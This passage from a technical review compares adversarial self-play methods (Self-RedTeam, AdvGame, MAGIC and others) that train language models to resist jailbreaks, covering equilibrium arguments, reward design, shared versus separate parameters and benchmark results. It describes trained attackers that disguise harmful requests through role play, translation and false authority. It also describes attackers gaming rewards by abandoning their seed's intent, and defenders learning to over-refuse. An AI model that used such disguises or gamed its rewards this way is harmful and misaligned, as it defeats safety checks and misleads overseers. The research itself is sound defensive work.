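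The harmful prompt and the discriminating defender also form an equilibrium. The attacker would lose a point by sending the harmless prompt, and the defender can't score above 0 against the harmful one. In each of the other four cells, one of the players would gain by switching.

Both equilibria have a value of 0, and neither defender ever gives a harmful answer, as the theorem requires. They differ only in how the defender would treat a harmless prompt, which the attacker never sends. La Malfa and colleagues call the discriminating defender an oracle and describe the two cases as the extremes of the defender's payoff. But every equilibrium of a zero-sum game gives the defender the same average payoff. The oracle does better only when ordinary users send harmless requests.

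For always refusing to be a best reply, the attacker must leave the defender no way to average more than 0. La Malfa and colleagues start from a reference attacker that concentrates on prompts where nothing beats a refusal, then consider attackers close to it. They measure closeness by total variation distance, $D_{\mathrm{TV}}$, which is the share of probability that one attacker would have to move between prompts to match the other. Their Lemma 1 shows that, for any defender,

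$$\big|V(\pi_A, \pi_D) - V(\pi_A', \pi_D)\big| \le 2\, D_{\mathrm{TV}}(\pi_A, \pi_A').$$

If the attacker in the table moves 5% of its probability to the harmless prompt, the distance is 0.05, so no defender's average can change by more than 0.1. Discriminating now averages 0.05, while refusing still averages 0. Refusing is close to the best reply but no longer the best, so the lemma alone is not enough to guarantee an equilibrium. The researchers therefore add the condition that, against the changed attacker, no defender can average above 0.

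No attacker can meet that condition if every harmful prompt has a safe answer that earns more than a refusal. In TriPlay-RL, for example, the defender earns 1 for useful guidance and 0 for a plain refusal. If the discriminating defender in the table also earned 1 on the harmful prompt, always refusing would never be a best reply.

A stricter definition of equilibrium gives the same result without changing the payoffs. *MAGIC* (2026) uses the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give the best available answer to every prompt, including those the attacker never sends. In the table, always refusing fails this requirement because discriminating earns more on the harmless prompt. It also rules out occasional unsafe answers to unsent prompts, since refusing would earn more. But a model in training learns only from the prompts it receives, so the designers still have to make sure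 some are harmless.

### What the harmless seeds change

Self-RedTeam supplies harmless prompts through its seeds. La Malfa and colleagues leave the seeds out of their model and call this a simplification without loss of generality. But the seeds matter when evaluating a defender that always refuses. With a fixed share $q$ of harmless prompts in the table, a defender that refuses only harmful prompts scores $q$ higher on average than one that always refuses, and Self-RedTeam's penalty for over-refusal increases the difference.

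The trained models still answered most harmless prompts instead of refusing everything. La Malfa and colleagues tested Self-RedTeam's versions of Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters. All three complied with at least 99% of harmless prompts written to look like attacks. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, they complied with 89% to 97%, down 1.6 to 2.8 percentage points from before training.

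However, the seeds and extra rewards mean that the models no longer play the game in the theorem. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues treat the extra requirements as rules about which policies the players may use. Both players must follow the format, the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts, and the defender must not refuse harmless requests. The payoff within these rules is still zero-sum, so they conclude that the theorem applies unchanged, but only against attackers that the rules permit.

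The proof needs a repair because its fallback is a defender that refuses everything, which the rules forbid. A defender that refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones safely can replace it. The attacker also can't send only $x_0$ if it has to keep sending harmless prompts. If $x_0$ is harmful, the attacker can send it for every harmful seed and leave its harmless prompts unchanged, which is enough for the contradiction. The repaired proof therefore assumes that some permitted defender can always tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Developers use the training to produce this ability, so the theorem can't be evidence that the ability is attainable.

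Nobody can enforce such rules exactly on a neural network, so Self-RedTeam uses the format and faithfulness rewards as penalties instead. The appendix represents their weight by a constant $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, the game with penalties becomes the game with strict rules. For a large but finite $\lambda$, Liu and colleagues cite standard results that bound the difference between the two solutions, but they do not calculate the bound for their system. If the weight is too small, a player can gain by breaking a rule, as the attacker did when it changed its seed's intent.

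The training rewards also weaken the connection between a non-negative reward and a safe answer. If $r_{\text{harm}}$ and $r_{\text{refusal}}$ are equal, a harmful answer to a harmless prompt earns 0, the same as a refusal. That answer would count as safe under the theorem's criterion.

### AdvGame's single equilibrium

Paulus and colleagues argue that AdvGame has exactly one equilibrium, even though its payoffs are not zero-sum. Their argument depends on each player's KL penalty.

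They solve the defender's problem first. For a given seed $s$ and rewritten prompt $x$, the best policy depends on the reward for each possible answer but not on how often the attacker sends $x$. Each prompt is therefore a separate problem, with the solution

$$\pi^*(y \mid s, x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R_{\text{def}}(s,x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. There is only one solution because the KL penalty makes the objective strongly concave, which means that it curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak. Once the defender's policy is known, the attacker's problem also has a single solution of the same form. It gives a prompt more probability the more reward that prompt earns, on average, against $\pi^*$. The two solutions together form the only equilibrium.

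The penalty also removes the freedom that allowed two equilibria in the table. The attacker's solution gives some probability to every faithful prompt that its reference model could write, so responding badly to any of them lowers the defender's expected reward.

But the defender's solution also gives some probability to every answer its reference model could produce, including unsafe ones. Suppose the reference model answers a harmful prompt unsafely 90% of the time and deflects 10% of the time, and the reward for deflecting is 1 higher. With AdvGame's penalty setting of $\beta = 0.1$, unsafe answers fall to about 0.04%. With $\beta = 1$, they would still be about 77%. A unique equilibrium may therefore be unsafe, and its safety depends on the rewards, the size of the penalty and the reference model.

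The argument holds for *tabular* policies, which have a separate adjustable probability for every answer to every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of just 20 tokens, so no such table could exist. A neural network computes all its probabilities from shared parameters, so improving its answer to one prompt alters its answers to others. As a function of those parameters, the objective may have many peaks, and training may stop at one that isn't the highest.

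As Paulus and colleagues acknowledge, the equilibrium defender's policy depends on the seed, whereas the trained defender sees only the rewritten prompt. Suppose the same request for a clean-up script could come from a harmful seed or a harmless one. The equilibrium defender would deflect if the seed was harmful and comply if it was harmless, but the trained defender has to treat both cases alike. Its best answer depends on how often each kind of seed leads to that wording, which the attacker determines. The trained defender therefore has no best policy independent of the attacker's, so the first step of the uniqueness argument fails for it.

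### Whether training reaches an equilibrium

Neither result shows that training will reach an equilibrium, and Liu and colleagues say so explicitly about their own. Players that keep responding to each other can cycle forever, as in the earlier example of requests hidden in fiction or a foreign language. La Malfa and colleagues add that because Self-RedTeam uses one model for both roles, the updates for one role can conflict with those for the other.

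*DACE* (2026) describes two other ways in which training can settle in the wrong place. The attacker may collapse onto a few high-scoring tactics, or the defender may forget how to resist earlier attacks. The paper defines forgetting as the average rise in the success rate of old attacks:

$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{H}_{t_0}}\big[\mathrm{ASR}_t(x) - \mathrm{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{H}_{t_0}$ is the set of earlier attacks and $\mathrm{ASR}_t$ is the attack success rate at step $t$. If those attacks succeeded 5% of the time at step $t_0$ and succeed 12% of the time now, $F$ is 0.07. A defender that stayed at the theorem's equilibrium could not forget in this way, because it would answer old attacks as safely as new ones. To reduce both failures, *DACE* adds a reward for varied attack strategies and has the defender train again on earlier attacks.

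Liu and colleagues find some reassurance in their training curves, where the defender's rate of harmless answers levelled off near 100%. But a curve can also level off because the attacker has stopped finding new tactics, or because the training updates have become smaller. Their schedule had reduced updates to about a third of their initial size by step 200, when training stopped.

Tests with other prompts are more informative, since the theorem allows no exceptions. Liu and colleagues trained defenders from four chat models that already had ordinary safety training. On disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, these defenders still gave harmful answers 21% to 54% of the time, so they were clearly not at the equilibrium the theorem describes.

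AdvGame's results also depend heavily on how the models train. One version adapts Nash-MD, an algorithm proven to converge for tabular policies. The adapted method would require each player to train against the other's equilibrium policy, which isn't known in advance. Paulus and colleagues instead use an approximation based on the current policy, and the original proof no longer applies.

They also generate prompts and answers with a running average of each model's recent parameters. Removing this averaging from their main version raised the defender's rate of harmful answers on disguised WildJailbreak prompts from 8.5% to 49.5%. The rewards and penalties that define the equilibrium were the same in both runs, so the equilibrium argument can't explain the difference.

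### Safe according to the judge

Even at an equilibrium, "safe" would only mean that the judge gave the answer a score of at least 0, so a harmful answer would count as safe under the theorem if the judge overlooked the harm.

Liu and colleagues checked whether their defender had merely learned to exploit WildGuard's weaknesses. They trained Qwen2.5-7B again with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and kept WildGuard for the tests. If the original gains had come from exploiting WildGuard, the test results should have worsened. Instead, 8 of 11 safety measures improved further, with an average relative gain of 4% across the tests. This is good evidence that the gains didn't come from exploiting a single judge, but the comparison would not detect harm that both judges miss.

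### Prompts the attacker never tries

In the proof, the attacker can switch to any prompt, but a trained attacker searches a much smaller space. Self-RedTeam's attacker rewrites at most 13,000 seeds, half of the full set, and a KL penalty keeps its writing close to the original model's. An equilibrium with a restricted attacker guarantees safe answers only to prompts that attacker could send.

Paulus and colleagues limit AdvGame to attacks in readable language because, they reason, a separate filter can catch gibberish by measuring how improbable the text is under a language model. GCG, an attack that uses the target model's gradients to assemble strings of tokens, often produces such gibberish. It succeeded on 25.3% of harmful requests against their Qwen defender, compared with 7.2% for PAIR and 10.0% for TAP, which search for attacks in ordinary language. A filter might have stopped many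 of the GCG attacks, but the researchers tested the defender without one.

Each round of these games also has only one prompt and one answer. Liu and colleagues tested their defenders with X-Teaming, which uses language models to plan attacks over several turns. It succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three Qwen defenders, compared with 76% to 88% against the original models. An attacker in the single-prompt game can't make a multi-turn attack, so the theorem would not cover one even if training reached a perfect equilibrium.

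## One model in both roles, or two

The equilibrium argument assumes that each player can change its strategy while the other's stays fixed. In Self-RedTeam neither can, because one network plays both roles, and any update to its parameters may change both how it attacks and how it answers. Other researchers give each role its own parameters. This usually takes more computing resources, and the evidence on whether it makes the assistant safer is mixed.

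### How one network learns two roles

In Self-RedTeam, the instruction tells the network whether to rewrite a seed as the attacker or answer a prompt as the defender. After the judge scores the round, each role's reward changes the probabilities of only the tokens that the network wrote in that role. Liu and colleagues add the two roles' losses together. With $P$ standing for the attacker $A$ or the defender $D$, training reduces

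$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{P \in \{A, D\}} \mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{P,t}\, u_{P,t},\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{P,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, u_{P,t}\big)\Big].$$

Here $u_{P,t}$ is the *advantage* of token $t$, or how much better the round went for that role than usual. The ratio $\rho_{P,t}$ compares the token's current probability with its probability when the network generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio more than $\epsilon$ away from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, which limits how much a single lucky round can change the network.

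Liu and colleagues calculate "better than usual" separately for each role, which they found critical when a single model learns from opposite rewards. Suppose the defender wins three rounds out of four and earns 2, 2, 2 and −2, while the attacker earns −2, −2, −2 and 2. The average of all eight results is 0 and their spread (the standard deviation) is 2. If both roles were scored using these figures, each of the defender's wins would count as +1 and its loss as −1. Training would then make most of what the defender wrote more likely and most of what the attacker wrote less likely, just because the defender usually wins.

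The defender's own average is 1 and its spread is about 1.73. Measured against these, each defender win counts as +0.58 and the loss as −1.73, and the attacker's values have the opposite signs. The rare successful attack now has three times the weight of a failed one, so both models learn mostly from it.

The main argument for using one model in both roles is that it takes fewer computing resources than using two. A second full network would need memory for its own parameters and for the other quantities tracked during training. Self-play with a shared model needs no more GPU memory than training only a defender on fixed attacks, but it takes 44% to 48% more time because the model also has to generate the attacks and learn from them. When Liu and colleagues added supervised examples to both methods, each took about three and a half hours on Llama-3.1-8B.

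They also value continuous adaptation. When an attack succeeds, the defender learns from it in the same update, without a separate phase of waiting for a new attacker. But this doesn't require shared parameters, since AdvGame uses two models and also updates both on every batch.

When one model trains in both roles, the finished product is a trained attacker as well as an assistant. La Malfa and colleagues used the published Self-RedTeam models as attackers just by giving them the attacker's training format. A developer with separate models can release the defender and keep the attacker private.

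### Safety Self-Play and its memory of failures

In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also train one model in both roles. They call their system Safety Self-Play and argue that a model that attacks itself can find its own particular weaknesses. But a separate attacker can also learn these weaknesses, because its reward depends on the defender's answers.

The judge gives each answer a score $s$ from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance with the harmful request. The rewards are

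$$r_{\text{att}} = \frac{s-1}{4}, \qquad r_{\text{def}} = \frac{5-s}{4}.$$

The attack reward $r_{\text{att}}$ and the defence reward $r_{\text{def}}$ always add up to 1. The stated objective is to maximise the average of $\lambda r_{\text{att}} + r_{\text{def}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the attack, and this expression therefore equals $\lambda + (1-\lambda)\, r_{\text{def}}$. If $\lambda$ were 1, it would equal 1 whatever the model did, so there would be nothing to learn. Any smaller $\lambda$ would reward only better defence. The method therefore needs Self-RedTeam's rule that each reward applies only to the tokens of its own role.

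All 5,000 training goals are harmful, and a plain refusal earns the defender the full reward of 1, so the reward does not discourage over-refusal.

The system's distinctive feature is a pool of past failures. If the attacker's reward falls below a threshold, the software stores the goal. If the defender's reward falls below its own threshold, the software stores the prompt that beat it. Later batches include some of these items, which the software selects by the priority

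$$(1 - \bar r_i) + c \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i + 1}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is the latest reward on item $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the model has replayed it, $N$ is the number of items in the pool, and $c$ controls how strongly the rule favours neglected items. With $c = 0.5$ and $N = 100$, an attack that the defender has failed against completely in nine replays has a priority of 1.34. A new one with a reward of 0.25 has a priority of 1.82 and goes first, even though the defender did slightly better on it.

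After each replay, the software replaces the attack's stored reward with the new one and removes the attack from the pool if the new reward has reached the threshold. This concentrates training on attacks that still work. But a removed attack isn't retested, so if the defender later becomes vulnerable to it again, the software won't detect this unless the attacker finds that attack again.

Wang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B with six attack methods, which succeeded 39% to 95% of the time against the original model and 1.3% to 3.0% of the time after training. On Vicuna-7B, an older open model, the attacks succeeded 2.6% to 8.8% of the time after training, and a rival method, ACE-Safety, did slightly better against three of the six. MART, an earlier method with a separate attacker, left success rates of 6.2% to 26.8% on Qwen. MART also differs in its training method, so the gap doesn't show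 that sharing parameters is better.

### Can better attacks weaken the defence?

La Malfa and colleagues object that a shared network can't adjust one role without affecting the other. They call the result *self-consistency*, meaning that the network settles into attacks and defences that suit each other, and the attacker stops putting real pressure on the defender. *MAGIC* raises a similar objection and claims that the two roles' updates inevitably conflict.

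La Malfa and colleagues base their argument on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises an objective fastest. With $r(x,y)$ as the defender's reward, as before, they define the two objectives as

$$J_D(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)], \qquad J_A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[-r(x,y)],$$

where the same network $\pi_\theta$ writes both $x$ and $y$. They then give the sum of the two gradients as

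$$\mathbb{E}\Big[r(x,y)\big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term makes rewarded answers more likely. The second makes a prompt less likely when the defender handled it well.

The formula doesn't follow from the definitions. As written, $J_A = -J_D$, so the two sum to zero for every setting of the parameters, and so do their gradients. The formula doesn't account for both ways a shared network can raise $J_D$, which are giving better answers and writing weaker attacks. The full gradient of $J_D$ includes both, and it cancels the full gradient of $J_A$.

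The printed formula is correct under the rule that Liu and colleagues actually use, in which each role learns only through its own tokens. The two directions are then

$$g_D = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big], \qquad g_A = -\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(x)\big],$$

and their sum matches the formula. This rule also closes off the most obvious form of collusion, because the defender's reward never directly reinforces a weak attack.

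The rule still allows indirect interference. If the network takes a small step of size $\eta$ along $g_D$ to improve its defence, the attacker's objective changes by approximately

$$\eta\, \langle g_A, g_D \rangle - \eta\, \lVert g_D \rVert^2.$$

The second term is the ordinary effect of a better defence, which lowers the attacker's reward even when the roles are separate models. The first term exists only because the roles share parameters. If the inner product $\langle g_A, g_D \rangle$ is positive, the two directions broadly agree, and practice at defending also makes the model a better attacker. A negative value means they oppose each other, so the same practice weakens the model's attacks and the defender loses a useful opponent.

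La Malfa and colleagues don't measure this inner product, so their argument shows that interference can happen but not how much occurs. Their analysis also leaves out the two roles' different instructions. A large network can learn to behave differently under different instructions, much as it can learn French and programming without confusing them.

They also argue from the two possible outcomes of an attack. When the defender resists, the update makes the attack less likely. When the attack succeeds, the update reinforces it and also trains the defender to stop it. They conclude that these pressures conflict and leave both roles mediocre. But two separate models would receive the same pressures. The only difference is whether the pressures act on the same parameters, so experiments have to settle the dispute.

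### One small adapter for each role

The remedy that La Malfa and colleagues propose is Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. They freeze the original model and train a small add-on for each role, using a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). If $W$ is one of the model's parameter matrices, LoRA replaces it with

$$W + UV,$$

where $U$ is tall and narrow, $V$ is short and wide, and only these two change during training. The width of $U$ is the adapter's *rank*. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-16 adapter for it has about 131,000, or 0.8% as many.

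The attacker and the defender use the same frozen model with different adapters, so an update to one leaves the other's parameters unchanged. The two roles still influence each other through the prompts and answers they exchange. The game uses the same instructions, seeds and WildGuard judge as Self-RedTeam. For Qwen2.5-14B, the largest adapters added 250 million parameters, or 1.8% of the model, and a full run took about five hours on three high-end GPUs.

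The next table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful answer on four tests. WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak use disguised requests, DAN uses jailbreaks that people shared online, and HarmBench uses attacks from many automated methods.

| Size | Version | WildGuardTest | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Original | 28.2 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 24.1 |
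| | Self-RedTeam | 23.4 | 88.5 | 60.3 | 15.6 |
| | Separate adapters | 12.2 | 72.1 | 32.0 | 8.8 |
| 7B | Original | 27.9 | 89.7 | 61.3 | 23.4 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 17.8 | 72.6 | 42.3 | 15.6 |
| | Separate adapters | 16.9 | 75.6 | 38.3 | 15.6 |
| 14B | Original | 14.6 | 84.5 | 64.7 | 11.9 |
| | Self-RedTeam | 11.6 | 66.1 | 46.7 | 5.6 |
| | Separate adapters | 13.1 | 70.6 | 44.6 | 9.3 |

La Malfa and colleagues compare separate adapters with Self-RedTeam's shared model on seven measures of resistance to harmful requests. With 3 billion parameters, the separate adapters did better on all seven. With 7 billion, each design did better on three and they tied on one. With 14 billion, the shared model did better on five. On plain harmful requests from WildGuardTest, the 14B adapters gave harmful answers 2.2% of the time, slightly more often than the original model (1.7%).

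One possible explanation for this pattern is that small networks have too little capacity to keep the two roles separate, while larger ones have enough for both. Another is that small adapters can't change a large model enough. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it both gives each role its own parameters and freezes the original model. Training a single adapter for both roles would have isolated the effect of sharing parameters, but La Malfa and colleagues don't test this.

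The adapters' clearest benefit is that they preserve other abilities, probably because the base model is frozen. On five tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the 3B model averaged 74.5% before training, 67.1% after Self-RedTeam and 73.8% with the adapter. At 14B, however, Self-RedTeam caused no loss.

The evidence on over-refusal is less clear. La Malfa and colleagues write that at 7B the adapter slightly improved compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous, from 91.2% to 91.5%. But in their main results the adapter scores 88.4% on the same test, just below Self-RedTeam's 88.8%.

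La Malfa and colleagues also report much worse figures for Self-RedTeam than Liu and colleagues did. On WildJailbreak, Liu and colleagues reported harmful-answer rates of 53.9%, 48.9% and 37.2% for the three sizes, all lower than the adapters' rates in the table. The original models did only slightly worse in La Malfa and colleagues' tests than in Liu and colleagues', so a stricter test explains little of the gap. If La Malfa and colleagues tested a weaker version of Self-RedTeam than its creators recommend, their comparison is biased in the adapters' favor.

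### Playing the designs against each other

La Malfa and colleagues also set each design's attacker against the other's defender, using 100 harmful requests and GPT-5.4 as the judge. The adapter attackers beat the Self-RedTeam defenders 17% of the time at 3B and 18% at 7B. In the reverse match, the Self-RedTeam attackers succeeded 6% of the time at both sizes. The researchers conclude that the shared defender is much more permissive.

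The cross-play alone doesn't show this, because the attackers differed as well as the defenders. Against the same untrained Qwen model, the adapter attackers succeeded 35% of the time at 3B and 24% at 7B, compared with 18% and 9% for Self-RedTeam's attackers. The adapter attacker's success rate at 7B was almost three times as high, which is enough to account for most of the difference in the cross-play.

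The tests give good evidence that the adapter attackers were stronger. At 7B, their prompts averaged about 251 tokens, against 90 for the Self-RedTeam attacker, and they hid requests more thoroughly in settings such as wellness advice or authorised security work. At 3B, part of their advantage was that the Self-RedTeam attacker often wrote a note about how to improve a prompt but never produced the prompt, according to an analysis by GPT-5.4 that La Malfa and colleagues reproduce.

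Still, a stronger attacker doesn't guarantee a stronger defender. At 7B, the adapter attacker was far better, but the two defenders scored about the same on the standard tests.

Separate adapters also caused a new problem in which some runs collapsed and the model typically produced a string of exclamation marks. One 7B run with rank-32 adapters seemed to be going well after 50 steps, when the model gave harmful answers to 21.7% of the disguised WildGuardTest prompts. By step 100 that figure was 80.7%, and the model complied with only 3.2% of harmless questions. La Malfa and colleagues used a rank-16 adapter for their main 7B results and acknowledge that larger models need careful tuning to avoid such failures.

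### Teaching the attacker before the game starts

*MAGIC* uses two full models. The paper reports that an ordinary chat model makes a poor attacker, because its safety training leads it to refuse to rewrite harmful requests. The method therefore starts by teaching the attacker with examples.

The examples start from SorryBench, a public dataset of 440 harmful requests and 8,800 rewrites of them in 20 styles, such as role play, slang, false appeals to authority and translation. SorryBench doesn't include the reasoning that leads from a request to its rewrite, so Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote plausible reasoning for each pair. The attacker also learned from 20,000 harmless requests that another model had rewritten to look suspicious.

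The game then uses 30,000 new seeds, half of them harmless. The defender trains for 15 steps while the attacker stays frozen, then they swap. On its turn, the defender writes four answers to the same attack and learns from how they compare. On its turn, the attacker writes four versions of the same seed, and the frozen defender answers each one. The researchers freeze the opponent to give each player a stable target for a short time, so that it can approximate a best response.

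In *MAGIC*, the judge, Qwen3Guard, gives the defender $+1$ for a safe answer and $-1$ for an unsafe one. The defender also gains 0.5 if it correctly chooses whether to refuse or help, and loses 0.5 if it doesn't. The attacker gets the negative of the defender's total, plus a small reward for the right format. Unlike Self-RedTeam, *MAGIC* has no reward for faithfulness, and the correct choice depends on the label of the original seed. If the attacker turns a harmful seed into an innocent question, the defender earns 1.5 for refusing but only 0.5 for helping, so it learns to over-refuse. When the defender helps with such a question, the attacker loses only 0.5, compared with 1.5 when it writes a faithful attack and the defender refuses. The attacker can therefore score higher by ignoring its instruction to preserve the seed's intent.

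### What *MAGIC* achieved

On disguised harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, *MAGIC* training cut Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 70.1% to 19.8%, compared with 44.2% for the published Self-RedTeam model. At 14 billion parameters, the rates were 7.6% for *MAGIC* and 40.2% for Self-RedTeam. The comparison gives *MAGIC* an advantage because it was trained with Qwen3Guard, the same judge used in the tests, while Self-RedTeam was trained with WildGuard.

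GPT-4o, a more independent judge, evaluated five automated attack methods against the 7B models. All five succeeded less often against *MAGIC* than against Self-RedTeam, by 4 to 12 percentage points. The same was true at 14B, where the gaps ranged from 3 to 26 points. *MAGIC*'s advantage is therefore probably real, although at 7B it is smaller than in Qwen3Guard's figures.

The result for Llama-3.1-8B is less certain. The main comparison gives a WildJailbreak rate of 14.7% for *MAGIC* and 21.4% for Self-RedTeam. But in the ablations, what appears to be the same version of *MAGIC* has a rate of 28.1%, which would be worse than Self-RedTeam's.

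At 14B, safety improved, but compliance with harmless questions that sound dangerous fell from 93.6% to 88.8%, and the score on a test of general chat fell from 38.1% to 31.0%. Self-RedTeam's chat score rose to 42.5% in the same comparison.

The ablations on Qwen2.5-7B help explain what the attacker contributes. All figures are percentages.

| Version | Harmful answers to disguised harmful prompts | Help with disguised harmless prompts | Help with harmless questions that sound dangerous | Chat score |
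|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.1 | 99.2 | 94.0 | 33.7 |
| Attacker taught first, then frozen | 12.7 | 91.6 | 81.2 | 23.5 |
| Attacker learns in the game but gets no lessons first | 8.0 | 87.6 | 88.8 | 28.2 |
| Full *MAGIC* | 19.8 | 96.8 | 94.5 | 33.2 |

The full system gave more harmful answers than either reduced version, but it better preserved the model's helpfulness. A defender trained without any attacker complied with only 49.6% of the disguised harmless prompts, since it had never practised on harmless requests that look like attacks. A well-taught attacker that keeps learning seems most valuable for teaching the defender which suspicious prompts are harmless.

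The attacker also improved. Against four models from outside the game, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded 31% to 64% of the time, compared with 25% to 47% for an untrained attacker. It also combined tactics in ways its lessons hadn't shown, such as putting a request into a role play and translating the result into French. Against its own training partner, however, it succeeded slightly less often than the untrained attacker (9.0% versus 10.5%), evidently because the defender had learned its habits.

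None of these experiments tests a version of *MAGIC* with shared parameters, so its lead over Self-RedTeam could come from separate models, a better-trained attacker, a stricter judge or a different training algorithm. The researchers warn that the attacker's exploration depends heavily on its initial training and its capacity.

### Update order and averaged copies

AdvGame also has two full models, but it updates them at the same time. A small mathematical game shows why the order can matter. Suppose the attacker chooses a number $a$ to make the product $ad$ small, while the defender chooses $d$ to make it large. The equilibrium is $a = d = 0$. If both players move at once, with steps of 0.1, the rule is

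$$a \leftarrow a - 0.1\,d, \qquad d \leftarrow d + 0.1\,a.$$

The squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% at every step, so the players spiral outwards. If the attacker moves first and the defender responds to its new position, they circle the equilibrium indefinitely without getting closer or much further away. In both cases, each player responds sensibly to its current opponent.

Language models are far more complicated. AdvGame's KL penalty also pulls both players towards their reference models, which tends to damp such spirals. *MAGIC* sets its KL penalty to zero and relies on alternating turns. The two systems differ in too many other ways for their results to show which order is better.

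AdvGame's other stabiliser is averaging: slowly changing copies of the two models write the prompts and answers for the next batch. A common way to maintain such a copy $\bar\theta$ of the current parameters $\theta$ is

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow \mu\, \bar\theta + (1-\mu)\, \theta,$$

with $\mu$ between 0 and 1. If $\mu$ is 0.9, each update moves the copy a tenth of the way towards the current model. One bad update therefore has little effect on the next batch of training data, and neither player has to chase every passing change in the other. The drawback is that the copies lag behind the models they represent.

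When Paulus and colleagues removed the averaging, the defender lost about two thirds of its improvement on disguised WildJailbreak prompts and gave harmful answers to 49.5% of them.

In the same researchers' tests, Self-RedTeam's shared model had a rate of 41.1%, so two separate models without averaging did worse than one model in both roles. This isn't a clean comparison because the systems also use different rewards and training algorithms, but separate parameters are not enough by themselves.

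| Design | Parameters | Update order | Main stabiliser | Reported failure or risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam | One network for both roles | Both roles in the same update | Separate normalisation of each role's advantages; KL penalty | Lower reasoning scores at 3B in tests by La Malfa and colleagues |
| Safety Self-Play | One network for both roles | Both roles in the same update | Replay of past failures | Risk of forgetting difficult attacks, which replay is meant to reduce |
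| Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play | Frozen base with one adapter per role | A separate update for each adapter | Frozen base; KL penalty | Some runs collapse into nonsense |
| *MAGIC* | Two full models | 15 steps each, with the other frozen | An attacker taught in advance; alternating turns | Less help with harmless requests and a lower chat score at 14B |
| AdvGame | Two full models | Both models on every batch | Averaged copies that generate the data; KL penalty | Harmful answers rise from 8.5% to 49.5% without averaging |

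## How much robustness the training buys

Self-RedTeam and AdvGame both make a model much harder to talk into giving harmful answers. The largest percentage gains are on plain harmful requests, which the models already refused most of the time. The gains are usually smaller on disguised requests and against attackers that adapt to the model.

### Self-RedTeam on fixed tests

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, Llama-3.1-8B, and a version of Llama that others had modified to remove its tendency to refuse. They tested safety with 11 fixed sets of prompts and three attack methods that run live against the model. Their main claim is that this training improved the safety of models with ordinary safety training by up to 95%.

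The paper doesn't tie this figure to a test, but it matches a result for Llama-3.1-8B. On the plain harmful requests in WildGuardTest, the model's rate of harmful answers fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a relative cut of 94.9%, or six fewer harmful answers per hundred requests. On disguised requests from WildJailbreak, its rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4%, a smaller relative cut of 68% but 46 fewer harmful answers per hundred.

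The next table gives the percentage of harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer, before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest, plain | 2.2 → 0.5 | 2.7 → 0.2 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 6.3 → 0.3 |
| WildGuardTest, disguised | 36.5 → 24.5 | 30.3 → 17.9 | 16.9 → 8.0 | 23.7 → 9.4 |
| HarmBench, disguised | 26.5 → 17.8 | 27.8 → 16.1 | 13.1 → 6.4 | 25.9 → 14.4 |
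| DAN | 51.7 → 33.0 | 39.0 → 22.2 | 21.7 → 10.6 | 54.0 → 23.9 |
| WildJailbreak, disguised | 86.6 → 53.9 | 86.4 → 48.9 | 74.2 → 37.2 | 67.5 → 21.4 |

Liu and colleagues also report each model's average improvement across nine measures of resistance to harmful requests, which ranges from 33.4% for the smallest Qwen model to 45.2% for Llama. These averages combine six measures that count harmful answers with three that count safe ones. On one of those three, the smallest model's score rose from 93.0% to 97.2%, which counted as a 4.5% improvement even though failures fell by 60%. On the six measures that count harmful answers, the average reduction is between 48% and 66%.

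The training caused little over-refusal. The models' rate of helping with disguised harmless prompts fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and they helped slightly more often with harmless questions that merely sound dangerous. The Llama model without refusals changed the most. Its rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak fell from 99.1% to 24.0%, but its rate of helping with disguised harmless prompts also fell, from 99.2% to 80.6%.

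### The cost in conversation

The game alone made the models worse at ordinary chat. Liu and colleagues measured this with AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the tested model's answers with GPT-4o's, with a correction for length. Qwen2.5-14B won 36.9% of these comparisons before training and 21.0% after. Its score for following instructions that software can check, such as length limits, fell from 80.4% to 69.1%, while its general knowledge score stayed the same.

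The recommended version of Self-RedTeam limits this damage by mixing in supervised examples of ordinary answers. The results above on safety and over-refusal come from that version. Adding the examples restored Qwen2.5-14B's chat score but reduced the safety gain on WildJailbreak by about a fifth. All figures in the next table are percentages for that model.

| Training | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Help with disguised harmless prompts | AlpacaEval 2 |
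|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2 | 99.2 | 36.9 |
| Fixed attacks | 51.4 | 98.3 | 22.5 |
| Fixed attacks, with examples | 50.5 | 98.8 | 35.5 |
| Game | 27.2 | 95.5 | 21.0 |
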